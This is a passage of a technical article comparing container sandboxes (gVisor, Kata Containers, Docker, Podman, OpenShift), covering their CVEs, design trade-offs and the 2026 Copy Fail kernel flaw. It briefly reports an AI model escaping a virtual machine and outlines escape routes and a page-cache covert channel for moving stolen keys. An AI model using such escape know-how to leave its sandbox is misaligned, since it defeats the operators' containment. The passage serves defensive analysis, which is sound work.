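Many attacks don't need a kernel flaw. Like a default Docker container, gVisor doesn't stop a program from filling the memory or sending data to the internet. It relies on the host's control groups to limit memory, and operators have to restrict network traffic themselves. It also gives the program access to whatever the operator has shared. If that includes Docker's control socket, the program could use it to start containers that don't run under gVisor.

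### Flaws in gVisor since 2018

The first gVisor flaw with a CVE number, CVE-2018-16359, let attackers rename files on the host, according to the US government's entry on it, NVD's *CVE-2018-16359 Detail*. The original report, *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability* by the security researcher Jann Horn (2018), describes a narrower flaw, in which gVisor's second layer, the filter around the Sentry, allowed the `renameat` call. A program in the container couldn't make this call to the host itself, so an attacker would first have had to take control of the Sentry. Google fixed the flaw in August 2018.

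A flaw that became public that November was closer to a full escape, though it never got a CVE number. Cybersecurity Help's *Race condition in gVisor* (2018) reports that a program in a Docker container running under gVisor could overwrite any file on the host. Overwriting the right file is usually enough to take over a host. The Sentry and the Gofer each kept track of the container's files, and the program could make their records inconsistent. The Gofer had legitimate access to the host's files and no sandbox of its own, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in the host's kernel. The Gofer now works from a root directory that contains only the container's files, so a similar mistake would probably do less damage.

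Another flaw from the same month, CVE-2018-19333, was in the Sentry's handling of shared memory. It let a program read and change the memory of more privileged programs in the same sandbox, including those running as root. Its discoverer notes in *gvisor lpe* (2018) that becoming root inside gVisor doesn't give access to the host, but the flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2018-19333* (2018). Writing the Sentry in Go helps protect its own memory, but the Sentry also manages memory for the programs in the sandbox, and a mistake in that work can still give one program access to another's data.

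gVisor's later CVE entries seem to include no escape by a contained program. A list on the software-tracking site releasealert.dev had only four entries in June 2026, including one for a flaw that let a root program with permission to mount volumes crash its sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) describes a flaw in `runsc`, the program that starts gVisor containers. During start-up, `runsc` kept root-like permissions for too long, which let unprivileged users read restricted files. The entry seems to concern host users rather than sandboxed programs, but the cause resembles that of runc's problems, since both programs need privileges to set up a container.

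This is a good record for software built to run hostile code, but the four entries understate the number of flaws. gVisor's developers normally request a CVE number only if a flaw crosses the sandbox boundary, so most flaws in the Sentry never appear on such lists. The shared-memory flaw of 2018 probably wouldn't get a number under the current policy. Comparing the list with runc's is also unfair, because kernel flaws that allow escapes from ordinary containers are listed under Linux rather than runc.

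### Frazelle's objection

When Google launched gVisor, it said seccomp, SELinux and AppArmor were hard to use as a general sandbox because it could be "extremely difficult (if not impossible)" to write a reliable policy for programs nobody had seen before. Frazelle objected that she had already done this for Docker. Before releasing the default seccomp filter, she had tested it on every Dockerfile on GitHub and recorded which calls it refused. She had no problem with gVisor's engineering, but thought Google's marketing left out how much the existing defaults prevented.

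Frazelle also expected gVisor to be difficult to operate, because administrators would have to debug a new implementation of Linux. She had seen no report showing that moving system calls into user space made containers safer. User Mode Linux, an older project that runs a Linux kernel as an ordinary program, had never been fully vetted for customers who don't trust each other. She believed that gVisor could not possibly be more secure than the container defaults and was surely less secure than a real hypervisor. She later added a link to measurements by James Bottomley, which she read as showing that gVisor used more system calls than a standard Docker container.

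The host's kernel still carries out every system call that a filter allows, with the arguments the program supplied. Docker's filter leaves more than 250 calls open, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025). In gVisor, the Sentry handles those calls itself. Even when the Sentry has to call the host's kernel, the program can't choose the exact arguments.

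Frazelle was right that someone could write a policy for unknown programs, since millions of containers have run under hers. But such a policy has to be broad, while gVisor's filter can be much stricter because it applies only to the Sentry. gVisor also uses the layers she defended, including seccomp and namespaces, as its second line of defence.

Her claim that gVisor *couldn't* be more secure now looks wrong because of the 2020 networking flaw, which a program could reach from a default Docker container but not from gVisor. But her request for evidence was reasonable, especially in 2018, when gVisor was new and had three published flaws within a few months. Her point about debugging still applies, since an administrator using the host's usual tools won't find a misbehaving program in the process list.

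gVisor's developers don't fully accept her ranking of gVisor below hypervisors. Their introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but gVisor's *Security Model* argues that the answer depends on what a particular virtual machine exposes. The code that imitates hardware can be more complicated than a simple system call, and on many systems nothing confines it. gVisor has no imitation hardware to attack, but the Sentry has to imitate a much larger interface, that of Linux itself.

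### Programs that don't run

Because the Sentry never passes a call through, a program can use a Linux feature only if gVisor's developers have reimplemented it. They aim to match Linux's behaviour, including its bugs, but deliberately leave out specialised features of particular file systems, network devices and kernel modules. Programs that depend on such features may fail, or run with some functions missing. DigitalOcean's *gVisor Container Runtime Sandbox* warns that some system calls don't work on App Platform, a hosting service that runs customers' containers in gVisor.

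A system call that behaves slightly differently from the Linux version can be harder to notice than a missing one, which tends to produce an error. gVisor's developers acknowledge that such a difference could in theory cause a database to save corrupted data. It therefore makes sense to run a program's full test suite under gVisor before relying on it, and not just check that the program starts. Programs that make many system calls or open many small files may also run noticeably slower.

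### Using gVisor with Docker and Podman

`runsc` follows the same standard as runc, so Docker can use it with existing images. The administrator installs it, adds it to Docker's configuration file, `/etc/docker/daemon.json`, and restarts the daemon:

```
{
  "runtimes": {
    "runsc": {
      "path": "/usr/local/bin/runsc"
    }
  }
}
```

This only makes gVisor available. Docker continues to use its default runtime for a container unless the operator asks for `runsc`:

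```
docker run --runtime=runsc IMAGE
```

Podman has no daemon to configure. Its `--runtime` option accepts the path to the program and goes before the word `run`:

```
podman --runtime /usr/local/bin/runsc run IMAGE
```

To check that a container is using gVisor, an operator can run `dmesg` inside it to print the kernel's log. Under gVisor, the Sentry generates a fake log with joke entries such as "Committing treasure map to memory...".

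Unlike an ordinary container, a gVisor container may miss files that an operator adds with `docker cp`, because the Sentry doesn't check by default for changes made to the root file system from outside the sandbox. The setting `--file-access=shared` makes it check, but also makes it somewhat slower. Shared folders don't have this problem because the Sentry checks them by default.

gVisor fits less neatly with rootless mode. `runsc` normally needs root to set up the sandbox's network. It then restarts itself without those privileges before any of the container's code runs, so a program that takes over the Sentry doesn't gain root on the host. This still leaves a privileged set-up program, which rootless mode is meant to avoid. gVisor's introduction describes a rootless mode for sandboxes that don't need a network:

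```
runsc --rootless --network=none do COMMAND
```

`runsc do` is convenient for a quick test, but by default it gives the command it runs read-only access to the host's entire file system. A program run this way could read the user's SSH keys, though it would have no network connection to send them over. Under Docker, `runsc` exposes only the image and any folders the operator shares.

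## Kata Containers: running containers inside a virtual machine

gVisor's developers had to write their own version of Linux, so programs that need a part they left out don't run. Kata Containers, an open-source project, avoids this by running the container on a real Linux kernel inside a small virtual machine.

Inside the virtual machine, the program still runs in an ordinary container. The guest kernel gives it its own namespaces and control group, much as the host's kernel would under Docker. The Kata Containers project calls the virtual machine around this container a "second layer of defense".

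### What happens when a container starts

Suppose someone starts a shell from an Ubuntu image. containerd, a background service that manages containers for Kubernetes and Docker, downloads the image and then calls Kata's runtime where it would normally call runc. Kata Containers' *Guest assets* gives the order of what follows:

1. The runtime starts a virtual machine monitor on the host.
2. The monitor boots the guest kernel with a minimal file system that Kata supplies.
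3. The guest kernel starts systemd, which starts the Kata agent, a program that manages containers inside the virtual machine.
4. The agent creates a container with the Ubuntu files as its root file system.
5. The agent starts the shell in that container.

The minimal file system is independent of the image the user chose. It may contain a different Linux distribution, and the program in the container doesn't see it. The guest kernel is based on the latest long-term-support release of Linux and includes only what containers need, so that it boots quickly and uses little memory. Most programs should therefore behave as they do under Docker, although an unusual kernel feature that a program depends on may be missing.

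Files and network traffic reach the guest through virtual devices. Most follow a standard called virtio, in which the guest's drivers place requests in memory that the host can also read. One device, virtio-fs, shares host folders with the guest. Another acts as a network card, and a third carries messages between the runtime on the host and the agent in the guest.

In Kata, when a program opens a file in a shared folder, the guest kernel handles the system call and sends a request to virtiofsd, a service on the host. This service opens the file through the host's kernel and returns the data, much as the Gofer did in gVisor's older design. When a program creates a socket, the guest kernel creates it and builds the packets, and the host only forwards them.

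### One virtual machine per pod

In Kubernetes, each pod gets one virtual machine, with one guest kernel and one agent. Each container in the pod has its own root file system and namespaces inside that machine. According to Kata Containers, a single runtime process on the host manages the virtual machine, however many containers it holds. The agent supervises the containers and receives instructions from the runtime, according to Red Hat.

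Two containers in the same pod therefore share a kernel, and only the ordinary container restrictions separate them. An attacker who exploits the guest kernel from one container can take over the other. If one program might be used to attack another, the two need separate pods. Docker has no pods, so each Kata container started with Docker normally gets its own virtual machine.

### How the processor separates guest and host

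Processors with virtualization features have a mode for guests, where the guest kernel has the usual powers of a kernel and can handle its programs' system calls without involving the host. When the guest does something that needs the host, such as signalling a virtual device, the processor suspends the guest and passes control to KVM in the host's kernel.

Memory works in a similar way. The processor translates the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory, using tables that the kernel maintains. For a guest, the processor translates twice. The guest kernel maintains the first set of tables, which lead only to the memory the virtual machine appears to have. KVM maintains the second set, which leads to the real memory. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* calls this second set EPT on Intel processors and NPT on AMD processors.

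The guest kernel can't change the second set of page tables, so it can't address the host kernel's memory. The processor enforces this restriction on the guest kernel itself, whereas an ordinary container relies on the shared kernel to enforce its restrictions.

An attacker who can write to the guest kernel's memory therefore defeats only the guest's restrictions, because the host keeps its own records elsewhere. The flaw in the guest doesn't give access to the host, but the attacker now controls everything in the pod, including its passwords and shared folders, and can use the guest as a base for attacking the host. Zhan and colleagues are thus putting it a little too strongly when they conclude that an attacker who exploits a virtual machine's operating system "cannot go outside the virtual machine".

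A flaw from February 2026 let a user in a container modify the guest's file system and run code as root in the virtual machine when Kata used the Cloud Hypervisor monitor. The equivalent in an ordinary container would be root on the host. According to GCVE's *GHSA-WWJ6-VGHV-5P64* (2026), the developers believed that the flaw didn't affect the host or its other virtual machines, except with QEMU on 64-bit ARM processors. QEMU couldn't make the affected device read-only on those processors, so a guest might be able to alter the image file on the host. The damage could then spread to any other virtual machines that boot from the same file.

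### What the guest can still reach

A hostile guest has four main targets on the host.

- The virtual machine monitor is an ordinary program that interprets requests from the guest. An attacker who exploits it gets the monitor's rights on the host, which may be broad or narrow depending on how the operator has confined it.
- KVM is part of the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of that kernel directly. All the monitors Kata supports use KVM, and switching between them doesn't avoid such a flaw.
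- Each virtual device has code on the host that processes data from the guest. This code can run in the monitor, in a separate process or, for speed, in the host's kernel. The kernel version is the riskiest, because an attacker who exploits it is already in the kernel.
- The shared-folder service opens real files on the host at the guest's request.

The runtime is also exposed, though less so, because it reads replies from an agent that an attacker with root in the guest could replace.

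A program in a container normally reaches these targets through the guest kernel's drivers, which send well-formed requests. Someone with root in the guest may be able to bypass the drivers and send malformed ones. An attacker therefore often needs one flaw to take over the guest and another to leave it, as with gVisor. But if an ordinary request can trigger a flaw on the host, the attacker needs only that one.

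### Choosing a monitor

Kata can use several virtual machine monitors, and the choice determines how many virtual devices the guest can attack. The table compares the four main monitors, using Kata's device and feature lists. It counts broad kinds of device, such as disks or network cards, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

| Monitor | Language | Kinds of device | Features lost compared with QEMU |
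|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | C | 6: agent connection, disk, network card, shared folders, persistent memory, real devices | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Rust | The same 6 | GPU support, some processor types |
| Dragonball | Rust | At least 5: the same, except perhaps persistent memory | GPU support, some processor types |
| Firecracker | Rust | 3: agent connection, disk, network card | Shared folders, all real devices, adding memory or processors to a running machine, parts of the Kubernetes interface, some processor types |

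QEMU can emulate much hardware that Kata doesn't need, and it is written in C, which allows memory errors that Rust mostly prevents. Operators choose it because it works with the widest range of hardware and software. Cloud Hypervisor has almost as many features and applies a separate seccomp filter to each thread, so an attacker who takes over one thread can make only the system calls that thread needs.

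Firecracker omits the most features, including shared folders. This leaves no shared-folder service to attack, but it means the operator has to put the program's files on a virtual disk. That suits a short job that receives input and returns a result, but is awkward for a developer who wants to edit files on the host while a program in the container uses them.

Dragonball is the default, and Kata recommends it to most users. Unlike the other three, it runs in the same process as Kata's runtime, according to Kata Containers' *Hypervisors*. This makes communication between the two faster, but it also means that an attacker who exploits Dragonball is already inside the program that sets up containers on the host. A separate monitor can run with fewer rights than the runtime. Kata rates Dragonball's isolation "Excellent", the same as Firecracker's and a grade above QEMU's, but publishes no tests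 with the ratings. Dragonball's rating seems generous, given that it shares a process with the runtime.

Operators who want to use Firecracker may need to check whether their version of Kata supports it. *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime* (Vancsa, 2026) lists only QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Dragonball for the runtime that became the default in July 2026, but Kata's documentation still names a Firecracker configuration file for that runtime.

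### Flaws in Kata itself

Kata's developers disclosed several flaws in 2026 that exposed the host. The flaws were in the software that connects the virtual machine to the host, and none involved the processor's separation of memory.

The first flaw let Kata's runtime mistakenly attach one of the host's disks to the virtual machine if a container image was malformed or had no layers, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-24054* (2026). By contrast, a default Docker container has four obstacles between the program and the host's disks. Kata 3.26.0 fixed the flaw.

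In May, a flaw turned up in how Kata's Rust runtime started the shared-folder service. Version 3.30 ran the service as root with neither a sandbox nor a seccomp filter (Bombo, 2026, *CVE-2026-47243*). An attacker with root in the guest could make the service create links, owned by host root, in sensitive places on the host outside the shared folder. This is the clearest example of how root in the guest can endanger the host. Version 3.31.0 fixed the flaw.

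Kata's developers moved to Rust partly to make the runtime safer, and Vancsa cites the language's protection against memory errors. That protection couldn't have prevented this flaw, because the runtime was working as written when it started a privileged service without confining it.

People who create pods, rather than the programs inside them, could exploit two other flaws. Kubernetes lets a pod's creator attach annotations, short pieces of text that other software can read as settings. Before version 3.31.0, Kata's default configuration let pod creators use an annotation to add their own arguments to the shared-folder service, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-44210 Detail*. This could give them access to files on the host.

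The other annotation flaw, CVE-2026-50540, affected both of Kata's runtimes up to version 3.32.0. A pod's creator could use an annotation to choose which configuration file Kata loaded, and Kata didn't check the choice properly. The configuration determines which programs Kata starts as root on the host, so an attacker who could also get a suitable file onto the host could run their own code there as root. Version 4.0.0 fixed the flaw. Operators who can't upgrade can have Kubernetes reject pods that use the annotation.

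Solar Designer (2026) reports in *Vulnerability in Kata Containers runtimes (both rust and go) (CVE-2026-50540)* that this last flaw became public on 20 July, but everyone involved forgot to announce it on the usual security mailing list until late August. Two days after publication, a Red Hat employee noticed that the public advisory mentioned only the Rust runtime. Operators using the older Go runtime could have concluded from the advisory that they had nothing to install.

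The annotation flaws were as serious as an escape for a company that lets customers create their own pods. They mattered much less to a developer who writes the pod's description and worries only about what runs inside the pod.

These flaws resemble those in runc, where a program with root privileges on the host also acted on something that a less trusted party controlled. Kata gives the container a kernel separate from the host's, but it needs more software on the host to set up and serve the virtual machine, and that software can also have flaws.

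Kata's developers have committed to defending this boundary. Slides from a 2021 talk at KVM Forum, a conference on Linux virtualization, describe a threat model in which every workload is untrusted and Kata must protect the host and other workloads. Kata therefore offers a security boundary by Microsoft's definition, and its CVE entries and fixes are consistent with that commitment.

### The objection that virtual machines get escaped too

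Dinaburg's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), published in August by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that an AI model escaped from a QEMU/KVM virtual machine. If attackers can escape from both containers and virtual machines, it's reasonable to ask whether the second kernel is worth the trouble.

Virtual machines can be escaped, but that doesn't mean they are as easy to escape as containers. A program in a default Docker container can make most system calls directly to the host's kernel, while one under Kata has to go through KVM and a handful of devices, which leaves an attacker much less to exploit.

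A virtual machine takes away most of the exposed kernel code, but it also adds some code that a default container can't reach. The container can't use KVM, because the host's KVM device isn't on its list of permitted devices, and it has no monitor or virtual devices to attack. If a host had a serious unpatched flaw in KVM and none in the system calls that Docker allows, the container would be the safer choice. That's probably uncommon, since the kernel code behind those calls is so much larger, but it means that exposing less code only makes a serious flaw less likely.

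A virtual machine's configuration can matter as much to its security as its design. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (Gurramkonda, Malla and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, finds that virtual machines generally separate tenants better than containers do but remain exposed to flaws in the hypervisor and virtual devices. It argues for comparing hardened configurations against a defined threat, since "no virtualization technology is secure by default". For example, a virtual machine running on an old copy of QEMU with every device enabled is a much easier target than one running on a current version of Firecracker with three devices.

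If AI models can exploit published flaws in virtual machine monitors and KVM as cheaply as in McCune's container test, operators of virtual machines will have to install fixes as quickly as container operators do.

Kata avoids much of the patching work that Garrett associated with virtual machines. The guest kernel comes with Kata, so an operator can update it by replacing one file on each host and restarting the pods. Fixing a flaw in the monitor means replacing the monitor and restarting the pods. But fixing a flaw in KVM requires a new host kernel, which is just as disruptive as it would be for ordinary containers.

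So a virtual machine is still the better choice for running a stranger's code on a given host, but using one doesn't justify leaving the host unpatched or keeping valuable credentials on it. What else is on the host may matter more than the choice of virtual machine monitor if an attacker is skilled enough to escape.

### What Kata needs from the machine

Kata Containers needs access to the processor's virtualization features, which is harder to get in a cloud than on a laptop because a rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine already. Cloud customers therefore need either a physical server ("bare metal") or nested virtualization, where the provider lets them run virtual machines inside the one they rent. The `kata-check` command tests whether a host is suitable.

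According to the trade publication The Stack, Microsoft's Azure uses Kata for a feature called Pod Sandboxing, which lets trusted and untrusted programs share a cluster, while Kata on Amazon's Kubernetes service needs bare-metal servers. gVisor's default platform doesn't need them. Red Hat describes another way to avoid nesting virtual machines, called peer pods, in which Kata creates the virtual machine on a different host or asks the cloud provider for one. The pod then runs next to its Kubernetes server instead of inside it.

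Kata fits best with Kubernetes. Once an administrator has installed it, the author of a pod selects it with a single field, as Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for isolated workloads, also does:

```
spec:
  runtimeClassName: kata-qemu
```

Docker support is more limited. Vancsa lists Docker among the tools that work with the new runtime but notes that the project tests it only with QEMU, so Docker is untested with the default monitor. The list doesn't include Podman. Kata's runtime is a plug-in for containerd, which Podman doesn't use. Podman users will find gVisor much easier to add.

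Kata can give a guest direct access to a physical device under QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor or Dragonball, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU then restricts which memory the device can access. But Kata supports GPUs only with QEMU, the monitor with the most code to attack, so a program that needs a GPU can't run under Firecracker with its three devices.

Privileged containers are less dangerous under Kata. Kata's example configuration for containerd doesn't give them the host's devices, so a privileged program has broad powers over the guest but not the host. It can still use those powers to attack the virtual devices, as the flaw in the shared-folder service showed, so it's better to avoid privileged containers with Kata too.

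Kata changes the result of one of the six attempts in the earlier table. The virtual machine has a set amount of memory, so a program that tries to fill the host's memory normally runs out of guest memory first. The virtual machine also uses some extra memory and makes the container slower to start. Network access and shared folders are as risky as they are without Kata, because the guest reaches both through devices that are working as intended.

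## One kernel flaw against each design: Copy Fail, 2026

On 29 April 2026, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel flaw that had been in most Linux systems since 2017. Hosts of every kind therefore had the same faulty code, and companies and engineers soon reported what the flaw could do on their own systems. Their reports provide a natural experiment for comparing the designs, though a messy one, because people tried different attacks and looked for different kinds of damage.

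### Changing a file in memory

The flaw is in kernel code that encrypts data for ordinary programs through a type of socket called AF_ALG. According to *copy.fail*, a blog post about the flaw, a 2017 optimisation let this code use its output memory as scratch space. That memory was sometimes part of the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of file contents, so a program could write four bytes of its choice into the cached copy of any file it could read. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice from a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, adds that the write worked reliably and didn't depend on timing.

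Theori's public exploit changed the cached copy of `su` so that it made the user root without asking for a password. The kernel didn't register the change and so never saved it to disk. Tools that check files on disk would have found nothing wrong.

Copy Fail's consequences for containers come from how container software stores images. An image consists of layers, such as a Debian layer with a Python layer on top. The software keeps only one copy of each layer on the host, so containers that use the same layer read the same files. The kernel then keeps one copy of each file in its page cache for all of them. Namespaces don't change this, because the page cache has no namespace. Walsh's 2014 list of things without a namespace didn't include the page cache, but his complaint applies to it too.

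Normally, one container can't change the files in a shared layer for the others. When a program writes to one of these files, the kernel first makes a private copy for the program's container. Copy Fail bypassed the usual process for writing, so the kernel made no copy, and other containers could read the altered contents.

Juno Im of Theori demonstrated this between two containers in *Copy Fail* (2026). A container with a standard Python image altered a library file, and a payments program built on the same image then loaded the altered version. Im also gained root on the host from an unprivileged container on Amazon's Kubernetes service.

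That escape relied on a design choice in runc. Its maintainers responded to the 2019 flaw by running runc from a private copy in memory. Im writes that they later replaced the copy with a read-only view of the host's file to save memory. A read-only view stops ordinary writes, but Copy Fail only requires a file the program can read.

The route through runc may not be the only one. *copy.fail* describes an escape on Talos Linux, a minimal operating system for Kubernetes, through a privileged networking container that shares a layer with ordinary containers. Talos has no shell and its root file system is read-only, but neither would have prevented this escape. Monitoring and security agents can also be useful to an attacker, because they often run on every machine and have access to the host.

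### Results by configuration

Nobody seems to have run the same attack against every design, so the evidence comes from people with different methods and interests. Docker, Red Hat and Google Cloud wrote about their own products. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) covers the company's hosted sandboxes, which use the Sysbox container runtime. *Copy Fail vs. rootless containers* is by an engineer who works on build servers for GNOME, a Linux desktop project. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* cover its Kubernetes service, which offers gVisor under the name GKE Sandbox.

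In the table, "tested" means somebody ran an attack, "argued" means somebody reasoned from the design, and "vendor's claim" means the vendor stated the result without describing an attack on that configuration. Every row applies to an unpatched host kernel.

| Configuration | What an attacker could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kubernetes container | Alter files that other containers use, and become root on the host | Tested: Im |
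| Docker before 29.4.2 | Become root in the container, and alter files that other containers and the host use | Vendor's claim: Docker |
| Docker 29.4.2 | Nothing with this flaw, but many 32-bit programs lose their network connection | Vendor's claim: Docker |
| Docker 29.4.3, with its AppArmor or SELinux rule active | Nothing with this flaw, and 32-bit programs work | Vendor's claim: Docker |
| Docker 29.4.3, with neither rule active | The same as before 29.4.2, through a 32-bit system call | Vendor's claim: Docker |
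| Rootless Podman, seccomp filter off | Become root in the container, which is user 1000 on the host | Tested: *Copy Fail vs. rootless containers* |
| | Alter files that containers from the same image use | Argued: *Copy Fail vs. rootless containers* |
| OpenShift with SELinux | Become root in the container, but not reach the host by the usual routes | Tested by the vendor: Red Hat |
| Sysbox | Alter cached files that other customers' sandboxes use, with no escape to the host observed | Tested by the vendor: Daytona |
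| gVisor | Nothing with this flaw | Vendor's claim: Google Cloud. Argued: Im |
| Kata Containers | Attack the guest kernel, but not the host's | Argued: Im, CERT/CC |

The gVisor and Kata rows have the best results and the weakest evidence, although the reasoning behind them is fairly strong.

### Docker's two attempts to block it

Docker's default seccomp filter had allowed AF_ALG sockets, and the attack needed no capabilities. Most of Gravi's hardening options wouldn't have helped either, because the flaw worked for non-root users and a read-only file system didn't prevent the write. `no-new-privileges` should have stopped the public exploit, since the altered `su` couldn't have made anyone root, but an attacker could still have changed files that other containers use.

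Docker released version 29.4.2 on 1 May, two days after the disclosure. Its new filter stopped programs from opening AF_ALG sockets through the usual `socket` call. Linux also has an older call, `socketcall`, which handles every kind of socket operation. Like `clone3`, it passes its arguments in memory that the filter can't read, so Docker blocked the whole call.

Blocking `socketcall` broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including the game server tool SteamCMD. Docker (2026) explains that its developers had expected the change to affect only old programs, but 32-bit programs written in Go always use the call, as do programs with older 32-bit versions of the standard C library. Leaving the call open was unsafe because a process on an ordinary 64-bit PC or server can switch to 32-bit mode and use it. Docker offered a looser filter as a workaround, but warned that code in containers using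 it could still exploit the flaw.

Version 29.4.3, released on 6 May, allowed `socketcall` again and moved the main block to AppArmor and SELinux. Both can check a socket when the kernel creates it, whichever system call the program used, so they can refuse AF_ALG sockets without affecting other sockets. Docker kept the seccomp rule for the ordinary `socket` call as a second layer.

Docker 29.4.3 and later still leave the 32-bit route open on hosts without AppArmor or SELinux. Docker acknowledges this later in its account, so its opening statement that users of these versions aren't exposed is too strong. The SELinux rule also depends on the daemon's SELinux option, which is off by default. Rootless Docker doesn't support AppArmor, so it probably has the same gap on Ubuntu.

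The seccomp filter had the same weakness for another type of socket, AF_VSOCK, which containers can use to communicate with virtual machines on the host. The filter already blocked these sockets through the ordinary call, but Docker didn't close the 32-bit route until version 29.8.0, released in September.

The episode still supports Docker's case for having layers that it can change quickly. The exploit became public before many Linux distributions had a fix, and Ubuntu still had none when Docker wrote its account, published on 27 May. Updating Docker required restarting the daemon but not the host. However, this protection came only after the disclosure, and anyone who had found the flaw earlier could have used it from a default container. Im notes that most production programs don't need AF_ALG. Docker could have blocked it years earlier, with little disruption, if its filter had allowed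 only common types of socket.

### What the rootless test covered

The GNOME engineer ran Theori's public exploit in a rootless Podman container on Fedora 43. To trace it, the engineer turned off the seccomp filter and gave the container the capability that debuggers need. The exploit made an ordinary user root inside the container, but the user namespace mapped that root to user 1000 on the host, an unprivileged account set up to run Podman.

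*Copy Fail vs. rootless containers* concludes that rootless containers handled "this container escape scenario as expected", but the exploit was written to make an ordinary user root on the system where it runs, not to escape from a container. The exploit succeeded, and the test confirms that user ID translation still works after someone becomes root. The test didn't include an attack on runc or another container, and because the filter was off, it couldn't show whether Podman's default settings would have blocked the exploit earlier.

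The engineer added a correction the next day. Containers that share image layers also share cached files, so a malicious build job could alter a program that another job runs later. The attacker might then get the second job's passwords or signing keys without escaping the container. The engineer still thought rootless mode made an attack considerably harder, because the attacker would have to find out which images and programs the other jobs use.

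Daytona had already found that this kind of attack was possible on its own servers. Before it fixed them, a program in one customer's sandbox could alter cached files visible to other customers on the same machine. Daytona observed no escape to the host. The company had little reason to exaggerate the problem, so its report is probably better evidence than a vendor's claim of immunity. It fixed all its servers within 12 hours, and stopped accepting new customers in the meantime so that an attacker couldn't sign up to use the flaw.

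User namespaces can't prevent the write because they change which files a program has permission to use, whereas Copy Fail works on any file the program can read. They do limit what an attacker can do as root afterwards, which is valuable on a developer's own machine but less so on a shared build server where the other containers are the target.

### Red Hat's Copy Fail test

Sean Rickerd of Red Hat got root in an OpenShift container within 30 seconds. He then tried to reach the host by entering its namespaces, changing the root directory, loading a kernel module and using control groups, but none of these attempts worked. The container ran in a user namespace with restricted capabilities, under rules slightly looser than OpenShift's strictest standard policy. Rickerd warns that results could differ for a container that an administrator starts in the default project.

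These are all things a program might try after becoming root in a container. They don't include the more direct attack of altering a file that something outside the container will run. Rickerd tested the flaw soon after the disclosure, and Im didn't publish the escape through runc until 19 May. Red Hat's result is therefore evidence that OpenShift restricts root well, but it doesn't conflict with Im's. It also doesn't show whether other containers on the same machine were safe.

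### Does gVisor share the host's page cache?

Im lists gVisor as an effective defence because it has a separate kernel and "no shared host page cache". The separate kernel is a good reason, but experiments by Abudraham and colleagues, published in July 2026, contradict the claim about the page cache.

Their timing attack on gVisor worked because a read is faster when another sandbox has already brought the data into the host's page cache. The Sentry still has to get image files from the host, which keeps a single cached copy that all sandboxes using those files share. The researchers found the same timing difference under Docker and under Kata with shared folders.

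For Kata with a virtual disk, the result depended on how the host stored the disk's data:

- If the data was in ordinary host files and the host cached them, reads without help from another sandbox took 1.7 to 2.8 times as long on average. This was true even with Firecracker.
- If the host bypassed its page cache for those files, the advantage disappeared.
- It also disappeared if the host kept the data on a dedicated storage device.

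Likewise, one ordinary QEMU virtual machine's reads affected another's timing when QEMU used the host's page cache, but not when QEMU bypassed it. A separate guest kernel therefore doesn't guarantee a separate page cache on the host. Im's description of Kata as having a separate page cache applies only to the guest's cache.

The timing attack is much less powerful than writing to the page cache, however. A program that uses it can't change the file and learns nothing secret from the contents, because the program could already read them.

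Patterns of use can still reveal what an application is doing. The researchers ran a WordPress website with its database in gVisor and tried to identify which of six actions had just taken place, such as logging in or publishing a post. They were right 97.7% of the time on gVisor's default platform and 49.7% of the time on its KVM platform, compared with 16.7% for random guesses. They first had to record what each action looked like, which a real attacker could do with a copy of the same software. Background activity on the host didn't necessarily hide the signal. In a separate timing test, it slowed uncached reads much more than cached ones, which made the difference between them larger.

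Two programs can also use the cache to send each other messages. On gVisor's default platform, the researchers sent about 290 bits per second with an error rate below 2%. That is slow, but an encryption key is only a few hundred bits long. An attacker who controls two containers that share a file could therefore pass a stolen key from one started with `--network none` to one that has a network connection.

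A program in gVisor cannot use Copy Fail. The attack requires the host's kernel to run its faulty encryption code for the program, and the Sentry handles the program's request for a socket instead of passing it to the host's kernel. Under Kata, the program can reach only the guest kernel's encryption code, so it can alter only the guest's cached files. The guest kernel still needs the fix to protect the rest of the pod.

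The shared cache does matter if an ordinary container and a gVisor container run on the same unpatched host. A hostile program in the ordinary container could alter the cached copy of a file in a layer that both use. The Sentry would then probably get the altered version from the host and pass it to the program in gVisor. Kata with shared folders should have the same problem, unless the guest has already cached the file. Abudraham and colleagues didn't test writing, but this follows from the sharing they measured. An operator who can sandbox only some containers should therefore choose the untrusted ones, because sandboxing only the valuable ones may leave them exposed.

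The Firecracker-based service E2B also claimed to be safe. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, credits the separate kernels and the absence of the faulty code from E2B's kernel. The second reason isn't specific to virtual machines, since leaving out that code would have protected an ordinary container host too.

### Fragnesia and the value of the default restrictions

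Copy Fail belongs to a family of flaws that let programs alter cached files. An earlier member, Dirty Pipe, became public in 2022. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed the related Dirty Frag flaws on 7 May 2026, eight days after Copy Fail. Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) followed in mid-May.

Fragnesia is a useful comparison because its effect is similar but its exploit is harder to run from a container. The faulty code is in the kernel's networking, and the exploit first has to create a user namespace to get the capabilities it needs. Rickerd tested it for Red Hat on an OpenShift cluster with a vulnerable kernel, using three configurations:

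- With OpenShift's default settings, the exploit couldn't create a user namespace.
- With a setting that let the container run as root, which organisations often use for older applications, SELinux still blocked the necessary namespace operations.
- With the privileged policy, a root user and no seccomp filter, the exploit created the namespace. SELinux then stopped it from setting up the user ID translation, so it didn't get the capabilities.

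SELinux was on in all three tests, and in the third, it stopped the exploit after Rickerd had weakened the other layers. This is good evidence for SELinux on OpenShift, but it doesn't apply to a host without SELinux or to Docker with its default settings.

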